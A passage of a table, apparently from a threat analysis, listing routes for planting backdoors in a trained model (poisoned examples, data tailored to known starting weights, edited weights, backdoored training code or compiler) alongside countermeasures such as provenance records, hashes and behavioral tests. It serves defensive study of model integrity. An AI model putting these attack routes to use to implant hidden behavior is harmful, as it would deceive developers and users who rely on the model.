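| Poisoned examples | a few hundred documents | no | control over the data, or a search for poison |
| Data tailored to known starting weights | the data, and a model with the same start | yes, if drawn after the data is fixed; no for public pretrained models | records of where the data came from |
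| Edited weights | the file after or during training | no | a check of every step and a matching hash |
| Backdoor in the architecture or training code | the recipe | no | an independent design, or a review that finds the backdoor |
| Backdoor from the compiler | the translation into a program | no | its own compilation, and tests of the compiled model |
| Unwanted traits that most runs share | the recipe, perhaps without any bad intent | no | tests of behavior, and a different recipe |
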